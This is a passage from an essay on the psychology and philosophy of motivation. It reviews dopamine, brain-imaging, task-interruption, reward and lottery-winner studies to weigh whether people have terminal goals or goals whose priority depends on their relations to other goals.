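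The formula contains both reward and value, so it looks as though it might reveal which things are ends. However, a burst of dopamine doesn't show which of the two caused it. The woman in the earlier example, who works for a day, gets paid and buys a meal, illustrates the problem. Suppose γ is 0.9, and on her first payday there is an error of 9 when she gets the money and none when she eats. She may be the earner, who gets a reward of 9 from being paid and expected nothing from either event. But she may equally be the eater, who gets nothing from being paid and already knew that money would buy a meal worth 10:

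- the earner: 9 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 9 when paid, and 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 at the meal
- the eater: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 when paid, and 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 at the meal

The two women's errors will remain identical however long they go on learning, as the mathematics of shaping implies. Telling the women apart would require knowing what each expected before she started learning. That may be feasible for a monkey tasting juice for the first time, but hardly for an adult who has spent decades learning what money is for.

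Schroeder could answer that the brain must represent the reward itself somewhere before it computes the error, and that this is where to look. In 2016, Ju Tian and colleagues recorded from neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons in mice. They found information about actual and expected reward spread over several brain areas, and many of the neurons carried a mixture of the two. So the brain may distinguish reward from value without keeping them in separate places. A separate kind of goal doesn't need its own place in the brain, but a mixture will make one harder to identify by measurement.

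Some researchers also doubt that dopamine signals prediction errors at all. In 2022, Huijeong Jeong and colleagues gave mice sugar solution at unpredictable times. The dopamine response to each drop grew as the mice got used to receiving it, which should not happen on the researchers' reading of the standard theory. They proposed that dopamine marks an event as important enough for the animal to work out its cause. In 2025, Lechen Qian and colleagues defended the older theory, arguing that it accounts for behaviour and dopamine in related experiments if the model correctly represents what the animal knows about its situation. Also in 2025, Francesca Greenstreet and colleagues reported a dopamine signal in the rear of the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The signal reflected how unusual an action was in the circumstances rather than how good its result was. Such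 a signal would strengthen whatever the animal does repeatedly, and could help to form habits.

None of this refutes Schroeder and Arpaly, who define desire by a signal's function rather than its chemistry. But if dopamine has several functions, they can't treat a dopamine response as a sign of desire without showing that it is part of the right kind of learning.

### Value signals that follow the current goal

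Other research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and the ventral striatum, deep in the brain. Activity in both rises when people choose things they like, and many researchers have described them as a value network. But in most experiments people had to pick what they liked best, so the most rewarding item was also the one that fitted the task.

*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated how much people liked an option from how well it suited their task. In each of two studies, 30 people rated consumer products, then chose from sets of four, picking the product they liked best in some blocks and the one they liked least in others. When the whole set was attractive, they were quicker to choose the best product but slower to choose the worst. In the second study, brain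 scans showed that activity in the value network reflected how much better the chosen product suited the task than the other three did, with an estimated effect of 0.22. The corresponding effect for how much more the person liked the chosen product was −0.03, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Someone who picks out the ugliest lamp does so because she wants to do what the experimenter asked, perhaps to earn her fee or to be helpful, not because she wants the lamp. Activity in much of her value network depends on that temporary aim. This favours the relational account, since it suggests that the brain compares options in much the same way whether they serve a lifelong goal or one adopted ten minutes ago. However, the network was also more active when people liked the set as a whole, whichever task they were doing, with an effect of 0.21. People's ratings of how much they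 liked each set showed the same pattern. A believer in terminal goals could take this as a sign of what people really want, although someone may like a rucksack only because she is planning a walking holiday.

In *How usefulness shapes neural representations during goal-directed behavior*, Castegnetti, Zurita and De Martino (2021) asked 30 people to imagine making an emergency landing on a desert island in a cargo plane. The participants rated 120 everyday objects for how useful each would be for lighting a fire and for anchoring a boat. The two sets of ratings were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.12. A wooden chair, for example, burns well but makes a poor anchor. The next day, participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between pairs of objects for one purpose or the other. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex followed the difference in the two objects' usefulness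 for the current purpose. Castegnetti and colleagues found no sign that it also followed usefulness for the other purpose or the objects' shop prices.

They also trained a computer program to tell from activity in this region whether a person was imagining a useful object or a useless one. When they trained it on one purpose and tested it on the other, it was right 52.0 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. It did no better when tested on the purpose it was trained on, at 51.8 per cent. The brain may therefore represent usefulness for different goals in a common code, but the evidence is weak because the program was only about two percentage points better than guessing.

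Schroeder could accept all of this. His theory is about the signal that drives reward learning, which needn't be the signal that helps someone choose between a chair and a safe. An experiment that Samuel McDougle and colleagues published in 2022 is harder for him to accept. Participants learned by trial and error which responses were correct, sometimes from points and sometimes from unfamiliar images that the experimenters had told them to treat as a success. The images worked as a substitute for points and produced reward-like signals in parts of the brain connected with dopamine. If these are the signals Schroeder means, then either the participants intrinsically desired to see a meaningless picture, or the reward system also responds to things people want only as a means.

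He might say that the picture merely predicted something the participants did want, such as being right. That is quite possible, but the example of the earner and the eater shows why the signal alone couldn't confirm it. Researchers could help settle this by announcing halfway through that the pictures no longer counted, then continuing to show them. If the response disappeared, the picture's status as a reward must have depended on the task. If the response lasted for days, the participants would have acquired a small new want during the afternoon of the experiment.

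Juechems and Summerfield go further than any of these experiments and suggest that people have setpoints for things like money and social standing as well as for food and water. A student who wants to become a lawyer, for example, adopts that goal and then values whatever brings her closer to it, such as good exam results, rather than comparing every possible future. Their evidence includes a scanner study in which people ran an imaginary zoo and were paid according to the number of lions or elephants they had, whichever was smaller. Someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants earned 2 units, so only another lion would have increased their earnings. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how far each choice evened up the numbers, regardless of the total number of animals. They concede that the conclusions may be limited because lions and elephants were both ultimately converted into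 money.

They also accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as taking another bite of dessert when they are full. And they acknowledge a difficulty with their proposal. If reward is progress towards a goal, the student can't have chosen her goal for its reward, because there was no such reward until she had the goal. She may have adopted it as a means to something else, or because her friends suggested it. For thirst, Juechems and Summerfield can point to a setpoint that animals are born with. For ambitions like the student's, they think the choice is at least partly arbitrary and admit that they don't know how people make it.

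## Experiments on people: substitutes, suppression and means that become enjoyable

Experimenters can easily give people a small goal, such as modelling an animal in clay, and stop them before they reach it. They cannot give a student the ambition to become a lawyer and then take it away to see what replaces it. The psychologist Kurt Lewin and his students ran experiments with small goals in Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, and some of these come close to measuring how replaceable a goal is.

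### Going back to an interrupted task

Lewin thought that people who accept a task acquire a "quasi-need", a tension that lasts until they finish the task or do something that substitutes for it. His student Maria Ovsiankina tested whether the tension lasts. In her main experiment, described in van Bergen's *Task interruption* (1968), she gave each of 28 people 8 to 12 small tasks and interrupted more than half of the tasks. Sometimes she handed over a new task, and sometimes she staged an accident, such as dropping a box of paperclips and asking for help. Then she busied herself with her notes. The participants went back to all 47 tasks that an accident had interrupted and to about four in five of the other 94 interrupted tasks.

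Gollwitzer and Liu report in *Wiederaufnahme* (1995) that when Ovsiankina told some people not to return to the interrupted task, they returned just as often but tried to hide it, which suggests that people weren't resuming tasks only to please her. Van Bergen doubts the results for other reasons. They aren't independent of one another, because anyone who has resumed one task without a reprimand knows that she may resume the next. Ovsiankina also raised her resumption figure for the 94 tasks to 88 per cent by leaving out one task and the three people who had resumed least.

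Later work nevertheless supports the basic finding. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined 21 publications with nearly 3,200 participants and found an average resumption rate of 67 per cent. One study of an online game supplied more than a quarter of the participants, but without it the average would still be about 64 per cent. Rates in individual publications range from 36 to 100 per cent, partly because the methods differ, and Ghibellini and Meier call their average indicative rather than absolute. They compare it with a chance rate of 50 per cent, which is a poor baseline because people with nothing else to do may pick up a puzzle out of boredom. Boredom may also explain why, in one study, patients with severe amnesia who had 20 minutes to fill returned to a puzzle that some of them couldn't remember starting.

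### What makes a substitute work

Kate Lissner, another of Lewin's students, gave people a second task to complete before they could return to the first. If the second task had taken the place of the first, they should have been less inclined to go back. They resumed the first task 85 per cent of the time without a substitute, 66 per cent after an easy substitute and 33 per cent after a difficult one. Lissner defined the substitute value as the rate without a substitute divided by the rate with one, so a value of 1 means that the second task made people no less likely to resume the first.

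| Experiment | Resumed without a substitute | Resumed after a substitute | Substitute value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lissner, easy substitute | 85% | 66% | 1.3 |
| Lissner, difficult substitute | 85% | 33% | 2.6 |
| Köpke, children aged 7 to 8 | 72% | 32% | 2.3 |
| Köpke, children of 8 at special schools | 100% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Köpke, special schools, almost identical task | 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

Similar tasks made better substitutes, but the relevant similarity was not always visible. According to Gollwitzer and Liu, Lissner thought that a substitute has to serve the participant's own purpose in doing the task, which she called the inner goal. For example, if two people are interrupted while translating an English text, translating a French text instead will satisfy the one who wants to show that he is good at languages, but not the one who wants to use her English. Gollwitzer and Liu suggest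 that the children at special schools, who had learning difficulties, may have understood their tasks very concretely. If a child's goal is to put particular pegs in particular holes, finishing a different task won't achieve it.

Wera Mahler's experiments support the idea of an inner goal. She interrupted people during tasks such as building a picture of a tower from mosaic pieces or solving an arithmetic problem, and had them finish in some other way. Describing how the tower would have looked was not an effective substitute, and they went back to the mosaic. Telling her the answer to the arithmetic problem was effective. Solving it silently was less effective unless they could let her know the answer or check it on an answer sheet. Those who thought the problem was a test of intelligence still gained something from telling her the answer after checking it, presumably because they wanted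 her to know they were clever.

These results give the relational account some support, because an observer could predict fairly well what would replace a sum from knowing which other goals it served, but not from knowing only that someone wanted to finish it. However, a believer in terminal goals would expect the same, because a person can exchange one means for another as long as both serve her end. To separate the two views, we can look at whether people still return to the original task after a good substitute. Lissner's participants did so a third of the time when the substitute was difficult. Some may have had a narrow inner goal, like the woman who wanted to use her English. Others may just have wanted to finish what they had started.

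In an experiment reported in 1939, Dan Adler and Jacob Kounin showed 22 small children two identical toy houses. One had part of a garden, with some trees and fence posts still lying beside it. They asked each child to make a garden for the other house. When the two gardens were about equally complete, they stopped the child and had him stuff a toy elephant. Once the children were free to play with anything, 20 of the 22 went back to their own garden, although they could have finished the other one. On a very small scale, this resembles Kate's refusal to accept another man in place of her husband, except that the children had hardly had time to build anything on their attachment. But the experimenters had asked for a garden only at that house, so the children may just have been doing as they were told.

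Gollwitzer and Liu found further evidence that the wish to finish a task doesn't depend much on what finishing will bring. They asked some people to think about ways in which an interrupted task was still imperfect, and others about ways in which it was already fairly complete. The first group was readier to resume. Two more groups thought about either the good or the bad consequences of finishing, and they didn't differ in their readiness to resume. If that result holds up, people give finishing some priority that doesn't derive from its consequences. Yet the wish to finish is usually brief, since it ends when the task does. Ghibellini and Meier describe a study by Johnmarshall Reeve and colleagues in which people went on playing with puzzles after they had solved them, so interest in an activity is different from the urge to complete it. The urge to complete is therefore a poor example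 of what people usually mean by a terminal goal.

Replaceability also varies with how a person sees the situation. In experiments by Nira Liberman and colleagues in 1999, some students earned points for completing a task and others lost points for not completing it. When the task was interrupted, those who stood to lose points were more likely to resume it, and less likely to take a substitute, than those who stood to gain them. A defender of the relational account therefore can't treat replaceability as a fixed number for each pair of goals.

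All these experiments assume, as Nowlis states in *Resumption of an Interrupted Task* (1941), that a person whose motivation to continue is as strong as it was at the interruption will resume when she gets the opportunity. That isn't always true. Ovsiankina noticed that ambitious participants avoided tasks at which they expected to fail, though presumably they still had a want that they didn't act on, like the brother who withheld the penicillin. The effect of substitutes is also less well established than the tendency to resume. Lissner's experiment isn't among the 21 publications in the meta-analysis, which averages over the conditions of each study and doesn't estimate how well substitutes work.

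### How one goal suppresses others

Substitution experiments measure whether one goal can take another's place. Psychologists have also tried to measure how one goal influences another while a person has both. The best-known work, *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002), reports six studies of "goal shielding", the idea that when someone thinks of a goal she is committed to, her other goals become harder to bring to mind.

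Their measure is indirect. A participant first names things she wants to be or do. A computer then very briefly flashes one of her goals or a neutral word, followed by a string of letters, and she presses a key to show whether the letters spell a word. Suppose she wants to be fit and well read. If she takes longer to recognise "read" after "fit" than after a neutral word, thinking of fitness has made reading come to mind less readily. The delay is a fraction of a second, so she wouldn't notice it.

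Shah and colleagues found that the more committed people were to a goal, the more it suppressed alternative goals. Anxiety, depression, tenacity and a liking for definite answers also affected the amount of suppression. Most relevant here, suppression was stronger when the alternative served the same overall purpose, as swimming and running both serve fitness, and weaker when the alternative would help with the first goal. So in Anna's first year at the choir, thinking about Ruth should do little to suppress thoughts of singing, though it might well suppress thoughts of other friends.

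This pattern fits the relational account, because the effect of one goal on another depends on their relation and on commitment. But a goal's accessibility isn't the same as its priority. A surgeon may go six hours without thinking about her daughter during an operation and love her no less. The experimenters also didn't measure power, which would have required removing a goal. Nor do the studies show whether terminal goals are shielded from competing goals better than instrumental ones are. Testing that would require comparing an instrumental goal and a terminal goal to which a person is equally committed, such as passing an exam she needs for a job and finishing a novel she is writing for its own sake.

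The suppression may also have a simpler explanation. *Inhibition in goal systems* (McCulloch, Aarts and colleagues, 2008) proposes that it is retrieval-induced forgetting, in which recalling some things makes related things harder to recall. For example, someone who practises remembering "apple" as a fruit may find it harder to remember "pear", although she has no goals concerning either. On this view, running suppresses swimming because the two are stored together in memory. The effect of commitment would also need explaining. Perhaps people think more often about goals they are committed to. If the memory account is right, we can learn much less about motivation from goal shielding.

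A related experiment suggests that links between words in memory aren't the full explanation. In 2003, Ayelet Fishbach, Ronald Friedman and Arie Kruglanski found that words for temptations, such as cake, made people quicker to recognise words for the goals they threatened, such as dieting, while words for the goals made people slower to recognise the temptations. If the words were merely stored close together in memory, one wouldn't expect these opposite effects. The asymmetry was greater when the goal was important to the person. However, this experiment was a conceptual extension of the 2002 studies by some of the same researchers, not an independent replication. Other laboratories have failed to replicate many priming experiments from that period, although the best-known failures concerned behaviour rather than the speed of recognising words.

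People can also protect a goal without coming to care more about it. Gollwitzer and Liu describe an experiment in which students had a task to complete over the Christmas holidays. Those asked to decide when and where they would do it were twice as likely to complete it. *Implementation intentions and shielding goal striving from unwanted thoughts and feelings* (2008) describes field experiments in which dieters planned how to deal with cravings for junk food and athletes planned how to deal with disruptive thoughts. The plans helped to shield their goals from these distractions, as Bratman's theory would suggest.

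### Means that become enjoyable

Ngo's account left a gap where it should have explained why some means turn into goals and others don't. Kruglanski, Fishbach and colleagues (2018) offer an answer in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation*. They argue that people enjoy an activity for itself to the extent that they experience the activity and its goal as one thing, which they call means-ends fusion. A man who walks in the hills to relax doesn't first walk and then collect his relaxation at the end. Four conditions make fusion more likely:

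- the activity and the goal have often occurred together
- the activity serves that goal and few others, and few other activities serve it
- the activity resembles the goal
- the goal follows the activity quickly

The model partly explains the difference between the pianist and the van driver. A child who plays for praise hears it as soon as she finishes the piece, and the pleasure of listening resembles the pleasure of playing. The driver's wages arrive at the end of the month, don't resemble driving, and could come from many other jobs. But he has driven for pay for thirty years, and by the first condition alone his job should have become enjoyable long ago. Kruglanski and colleagues don't say how to weigh the conditions, so they could have explained the opposite result almost as easily.

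The fourth condition is easier to test. Kaitlin Woolley and Ayelet Fishbach (2018), in *It's About Time*, varied when people received a reward and kept its size the same. In one study, people were more interested in watching a news programme for its own sake when their attention was drawn to a more immediate benefit of watching it rather than a delayed one. In others, people who worked on a task for an early bonus were more intrinsically motivated than those whose bonus came later, and in one study they were also more motivated than those who got no bonus. The early bonus affected how much people enjoyed the activity, but not how important they thought its outcome was. A larger reward didn't have the same effect as an earlier one.

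If Woolley and Fishbach are right, the priority a means gains depends on something other than its contribution to another goal. If two jobs bring in the same money, a person could come to like one more only because it pays daily. The equations for the choir can represent this only by letting underived priority grow over time, at a rate that depends on when rewards arrive. That fits Ngo's claim that means can become goals.

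These experiments last only minutes, though. The evidence of conversion would be stronger if participants still chose the activity weeks later, when they knew that no bonus would ever follow. It is also unclear whether people want a fused activity for its own sake. The hill walker might lose interest if walking stopped relaxing him. Fusion need not amount to functional autonomy, the psychological term for motives that have outlived their original purpose.

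### Rewards that spoil enjoyment

A reward can also have the opposite effect. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied 51 nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of them a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave the same certificate to others as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, they put pens out in the classroom and recorded how much of their free time the children spent drawing:

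| What happened earlier | Share of free time spent drawing |
|---|---|
| Expected a certificate and received one | 8.6% |
| Received a certificate as a surprise | 18.1% |
| Received no certificate | 16.7% |

The children who had expected a certificate drew about half as much as the others. Disappointment at getting no certificate this time can't be the whole explanation, because the children who had received one as a surprise weren't getting one this time either.

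This is a kind of removal test, and surprisingly, the goal of drawing ended up with a lower priority than it had before the certificate was offered. If the certificate had only added support to the goal, taking it away should have restored the original priority, as closing the choir brought Anna's friendship with Ruth back to 3. Lepper and colleagues proposed that the children came to think of drawing as something they did to get a certificate. In terms of the choir example, some of the goal's underived priority had turned into support from another goal, and that support then disappeared.

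The result is awkward for the relational account because it suggests that whether someone does a thing for itself or for a reward matters, not just how strongly she wants to do it. It is also awkward for believers in terminal goals, who have to accept that a small reward can weaken such a goal in an afternoon. This is consistent with terminal goals that can change, but it makes them look less like the foundation for other goals.

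Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments of this kind. Expected tangible rewards reduced what people later did of their own accord by 0.36 standard deviations on average, a modest effect. Unexpected rewards had almost no effect, and praise produced an increase of 0.33. The reduction appeared with interesting tasks but not dull ones. Judy Cameron and colleagues, who had disputed how common this reduction was, concluded in 2001 that rewards can increase later interest in a dull task. This difference between tasks may explain part of the conflict with Woolley and Fishbach. Someone who already enjoys drawing can lose interest when she gets a new reason to draw, whereas someone paid at once for a tedious job has little interest to lose and may gain some. But the difference can't explain why the timing of a bonus matters.

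Payment also affects whether people resume unfinished tasks. In a 1982 study by Kenneth McGraw and Jirina Fiala, which Ghibellini and Meier discuss, people were noticeably less likely to return to an interrupted puzzle if they knew beforehand that the experimenters would pay them for taking part. McGraw and Fiala's explanation, which resembles Lissner's idea of inner goals, was that the paid participants' goal was to take part, and they had achieved it whether or not they finished the puzzle.

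### Needs that nothing else replaces

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan explain the effects of reward differently. According to their self-determination theory, everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly and not under pressure), competence (being effective) and relatedness (being close to other people). A promised certificate can feel like a way of controlling a child, which threatens her autonomy. Sincere praise shows her that she draws well, which supports her competence. Deci and Ryan compare the needs to nutrients. They think success can't make up for loneliness, just as protein can't make up for a lack of vitamin C.

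In psychology, this is the most direct rival to the relational account. If it is right, human nature makes a few things irreplaceable, whatever a person has built around them. It would also explain why many goals are easy to exchange. A woman can give up tennis for chess without regret if chess gives her as much competence and company.

Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested whether the needs are universal in a 2015 study. They gave questionnaires to 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, whose average age was about 20. People who felt a need was satisfied reported greater well-being, and people who felt it was frustrated reported more signs of ill-being. Each need made its own contribution when the researchers held the other two constant. The pattern was much the same in all four countries, and it didn't depend on how strongly a person wanted the need satisfied. In an earlier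 sample of 685 adolescents from Belgium and China, autonomy and competence each made a separate contribution to well-being, but relatedness did not.

The answers came from one set of questionnaires, so they can't show what caused what. Cheerfulness may make people feel freer, more capable and better loved. Four countries are also a small sample of human cultures, and the young people who fill in such questionnaires may differ less from country to country than the general populations do.

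A more serious problem is that the analysis doesn't test whether one need can replace another. Suppose well-being were the sum of three scores out of 10, one for each need. Someone with 7 for each would have a total of 21, and so would someone with 1 for autonomy and 10 for each of the others. Each need would contribute separately, as Chen and colleagues found, yet competence and friendship would fully make up for a lack of autonomy. If nothing could replace autonomy, the second person should be much worse off. Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reported in 2006 that people with three similar scores had higher well-being than people with the same total spread unevenly. This suggests that the needs are not fully interchangeable, but it is far from showing that none can compensate for another.

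A need in this sense may not be a goal. Sailors with scurvy needed vitamin C before anyone had heard of it. Chen and colleagues found that satisfying a need was associated with well-being even in people who had little desire for it. This supports the comparison with nutrients but weakens the connection with motivation, because showing that autonomy benefits someone who doesn't want it doesn't show that he pursues it.

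Sheldon and Alexander Gunz tried to make that connection in 2009 and found that people who felt short of one of the three experiences wanted more of that one in particular. If the needs were interchangeable as motives, lonely people should have wanted success about as much as company. But what people say they want is weaker evidence than what they do when a substitute is available. An experimenter could use Lissner's method by leaving people out of a group, letting some of them succeed at a difficult puzzle, and then checking whether they look for company as eagerly as those who had no puzzle.

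## Observation of lives: what people keep doing when the reason is gone

Experimenters can follow a new want for an afternoon or a few weeks. To find out whether a means has permanently become an end, we have to study people whose original reason for pursuing it disappeared years ago.

### Mill on money

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), writes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles". People want it for what it buys. Yet many come to care more about having it than about spending it, and this desire can keep growing while their desire for the things it buys fades. Mill explains this by association, since money has so often led to pleasure that possessing it becomes pleasant. He thinks the same happens with power and fame, but money is the clearer case because power and fame please people a little from the start.

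Mill also held that happiness is the only thing anyone desires as an end. To reconcile this with the miser, he said that the miser wants money as part of his happiness. G. E. Moore ridiculed this answer in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins can't be part of a feeling. Moore concluded that Mill had "broken down the distinction between means and ends" on which his own theory rested. This is a good objection to the claim that people desire only happiness. But Moore doesn't dispute the part of Mill's argument that matters here, that misers want money for its own sake.

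Association alone can't explain misers, since almost everyone has learned to connect money with pleasure but few people hoard it. Mill adds that power and fame attract people so strongly because they help with so many other wishes. This would fit the relational account, because a goal would gain priority of its own by having served many others. However, the theory of means-ends fusion predicts that a means is more likely to become enjoyable if it serves few goals.

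Mill distinguishes a want that has outlived its purpose from a habit that has done so. He says people often keep doing things from habit after they stop desiring them, or desire them only because they are in the habit of willing them. A retired shopkeeper who still counts his change twice may be doing so only out of habit.

### Allport's functional autonomy

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), the psychologist Gordon Allport turned Mill's observation into a general theory of adult motivation. Freud and others had traced adult motives to a few inborn drives, which they thought still powered them. Allport replied that a motive's link to its origin is only historical, just as a grown tree came from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it.

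One of Allport's examples is a sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and is now a wealthy banker, but longs for the sea more than ever. Another is a good workman who can't bear to do a careless job, even when careful work loses him money. His best example is a woman who doesn't want her baby and at first looks after it only because she fears the law and the neighbours' gossip. She grows to love the child. Years later her son is a criminal who drains her savings, and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him, but she stands by him. Their disapproval, which was one of her original reasons for looking after him, is now a reason to stop.

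Allport's theory is that motives become independent of their past, which doesn't show that they are terminal. The banker no longer needs the sea for his living, but he may want it because it reminds him of being young, much as Rudolph treasures his ring because of his marriage. Allport's later definition, which Tarabay and Teunisse (2020) quote, also leaves this possibility open, since it requires only that the tensions behind an acquired motive differ in kind from the earlier ones.

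Critics usually complain that functional autonomy names a change without explaining it. William McDougall, a psychologist who traced all motives to instincts, had already asked why, if skills can turn into motives, people don't feel a growing urge to walk or get dressed. Allport answered that a skill drives a person only while it is imperfect. A child learning to walk does it for its own sake, while an adult walks to get somewhere. Art, science and love are never finished, so they can hold someone's interest for life.

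This helps answer the question Ngo left open about the pianist and the van driver, because the driver probably mastered his round in a month and no pianist ever finishes learning to play. But it can't be the full answer, because plenty of people give up the guitar while they are still bad at it, and the banker's longing for the sea doesn't come from an unfinished skill. Allport also cites evidence that people tend to be interested in what they do well. That fits his theory, but people also get better at things that already interested them.

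One of Allport's last doctoral students, writing in the Association for Psychological Science's *Social Psychology Then and Now*, suggests that the term fell out of use because the theories it opposed had declined and nearly everyone now accepts the idea. But wide acceptance doesn't show how common the change is. Allport picked cases in which the motive survived and didn't count the former sailors who lost interest in the sea. Estimating how often a goal outlasts its reason requires a group of people who all lost the same reason, including those who then gave up the goal.

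### What people say they would do without the need for pay

Most people work at least partly for money, and a large lottery prize takes that reason away. Long before anyone studied many winners, Nancy Morse and Robert Weiss asked a national sample of employed American men in 1955 whether they would go on working if they inherited enough to live on comfortably. About 80 per cent said yes. *The Function and Meaning of Work and the Job* (Vecchio, 1980) reports the original study's conclusion that work also gave people company, fulfilment and relief from boredom. When Vecchio repeated the study, most workers still gave such reasons, but a larger share than before worked only for money.

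The answers depend on the question and the people asked. In August 2004, Gallup interviewed 580 American workers, and 54 per cent said they would keep working if they won the lottery. Harpaz (2002), in *Expressing a wish to continue or stop working*, reports that about 90 per cent of workers in two Israeli samples said they would keep working when asked to imagine having no financial reason to. That question may call to mind an ordinary week without bills more than a sudden fortune. People may also say yes because they don't want to seem lazy.

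### What lottery winners report

Arvey, Harpaz and Liao, in *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners* (2004), sent questionnaires to winners of lotteries in Ohio and Iowa. Their final sample was 117 people who had been working when they won. The prizes ranged from $23,000 to $31.8 million and averaged $3.63 million. One hundred of the winners, or 85.5 per cent, had kept working or returned to work after a break, and 63 per cent of the sample had stayed full-time with the same employer. One, a 64-year-old bus driver who won $20 million, called the prize "just a bonus that came my way".

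Winners who kept working had won $2.59 million on average, which implies an average of nearly $10 million for the 17 who stopped. Arvey and colleagues also asked winners how central work was to their lives. Those who considered it more central were less likely to quit, and this difference was larger among those with big prizes. One would expect this, because someone who wins $23,000 has to keep working whatever he thinks of his job, so the removal test doesn't apply to him.

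However, only 16 per cent of the winners who were sent a questionnaire returned it. Arvey and colleagues compared early repliers with late ones, on the assumption that late repliers are more like people who never reply. Only one of 56 comparisons showed a clear difference, which could easily be chance, but it was that late repliers were less satisfied with their jobs. Dissatisfied winners were more likely to quit, so the people who never replied may well have stopped working more often than those who did. The figures also varied widely across earlier surveys by H. Roy Kaplan. In one, nearly 80 per cent of people who won a million dollars left their jobs, while in a later one only 11 per cent of winners did.

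The winners also answered after they had won, so a woman who kept her job may have decided afterwards that work must be important to her. Arvey and colleagues found no relation between the size of the prize and how central people said work was. This counts against the idea that winning itself changed their attitudes, but it doesn't rule out this kind of rationalisation.

### What earnings records show

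Official records include people who don't reply to surveys. Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, in *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), matched three Swedish lotteries to government registers and followed 200,937 players aged 21 to 64. The researchers compared people who had the same chance of each prize. For example, some scratch-card winners appeared on a morning television show and drew a second ticket worth between 50,000 and 5 million kronor, so the amount they won there depended only on luck. Most prizes were small, but nearly 1,500 were worth over a million kronor, or about $140,000.

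Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1 per cent of the prize, so a million kronor reduced them by about 11,000 kronor, or 5.5 per cent of the average. Most of the drop came from working fewer hours, and winners were no more likely to change employer or occupation. For someone on a 40-hour week, a 5.5 per cent cut is about two hours. That person would still count as working in a questionnaire like the one in Ohio, so the two studies agree more than they seem to.

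American studies usually report the effect per dollar of yearly income, which makes them hard to compare with the Swedish one. In 2001 Guido Imbens and colleagues found that Massachusetts winners, whose prizes came in yearly instalments, earned about 11 cents less for each dollar they received. Mikhail Golosov and colleagues (2024), using American tax records, found that households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. If a Swedish winner spreads a million kronor over 20 years, ignoring interest, she has an extra 50,000 a year, and the 11,000 drop in her yearly earnings is 22 per cent of that. If she spreads it over 40 years, the figure is 44 per cent, so the size of the response depends on the period assumed. The studies also differ in whose earnings they count. In Sweden, including the winner's spouse made the response 23 per cent larger.

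A million kronor was about six years' income for a typical Swede, so most of these winners still needed to earn. If earnings kept falling at the same rate as prizes grew, it would take a prize of about 18 million kronor, or $2.5 million, to bring average earnings to zero. Many of the American winners who kept their jobs had won that much or more. Either the effect levels off as prizes grow, because some people want to work however much money they have, or the survey mostly reached such people.

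The Swedish records do help test whether winners kept working out of habit. If habit had been the main reason, their earnings should have declined gradually over the years. Instead, earnings fell immediately and then stayed at about the same lower level for more than ten years.

### Why continued work doesn't show that work is an end

A lottery prize can replace a salary, but it doesn't supply colleagues, a position in the town or a reason to get up. Suppose one winner's job had a priority of 10 before the prize, with 6 from her need for money and 4 from the company of her colleagues. Another winner's job also got 6 from his need for money, but its other 4 came from liking the work itself. After the win, both jobs have a priority of 4, and both people keep working. Only the second person has a goal with underived priority. The lottery studies can't distinguish these cases, and asking the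 winners how central work is to their lives wouldn't either, since both could truthfully say that it is very important.

To distinguish them, one would have to remove the other supports as well, or offer them without the work:

| Why the winner still works | Her old colleagues all retire | Someone offers the same company and timetable without the work |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Loses interest in the job | Accepts |
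| Habit | Carries on for a while | Accepts once the new routine is established |
| The work itself | Carries on | Refuses, or accepts and finds somewhere else to do the work |

Events sometimes remove people's reason for doing something, which shows what they keep doing without it. When a furniture factory closes and pays its staff generous pensions, some of them may give up woodworking but still meet every week at a café, while others set up workshops in their garages. A researcher who had asked them beforehand why they worked could check whether their answers predicted what they did afterward.

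But some supports can't be removed separately. Arvey and colleagues include a sense of accomplishment among the things that work provides besides money. A cabinet-maker's sense of accomplishment comes from making good cabinets, so nobody could give it to him without the cabinets. His work is closer to a constitutive end, like the two-mile run in Schmidtz's example, than to a means to that feeling.

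### Giving up goals that are out of reach

A lottery win removes the reason for a goal but leaves the goal possible. Often the reverse happens, as when an injury ends the career of a runner who wants to run as much as ever. The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and colleagues developed a questionnaire in which people rate how easily they abandon goals they can no longer reach and how easily they find new ones. In 2003 they reported that people who found both easier tended to have higher well-being. One of their studies included parents of children with cancer, who had often had to put other plans aside. A 2020 meta-analysis by Meaghan Barlow, Wrosch and Jennifer McGrath confirmed the pattern, but the associations were small, and finding new goals was more closely linked to well-being than letting go of old ones.

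These findings suggest that how replaceable a goal is depends partly on the person who has it, as well as on how her goals fit together. Two injured runners with the same friends, job and love of running might differ in how soon they take up rowing. The relational account, as Ngo states it, does not include such differences between people, but he could add them without giving up his main claim.

If goals become hard to replace because other goals depend on them, people should also find it hardest to give up the goals with the most dependents. Wrosch's questionnaire can't test this, because it gives each person one score for giving up goals in general. To test it directly, researchers would need to ask people to list their goals and say which depend on which, then record how long each person kept pursuing any that became impossible. They would also have to measure how much people enjoyed each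 goal for itself. A runner whose friends and job both come from running has probably loved it for years, so her love of it could explain her persistence just as well as the goals that depend on it could.

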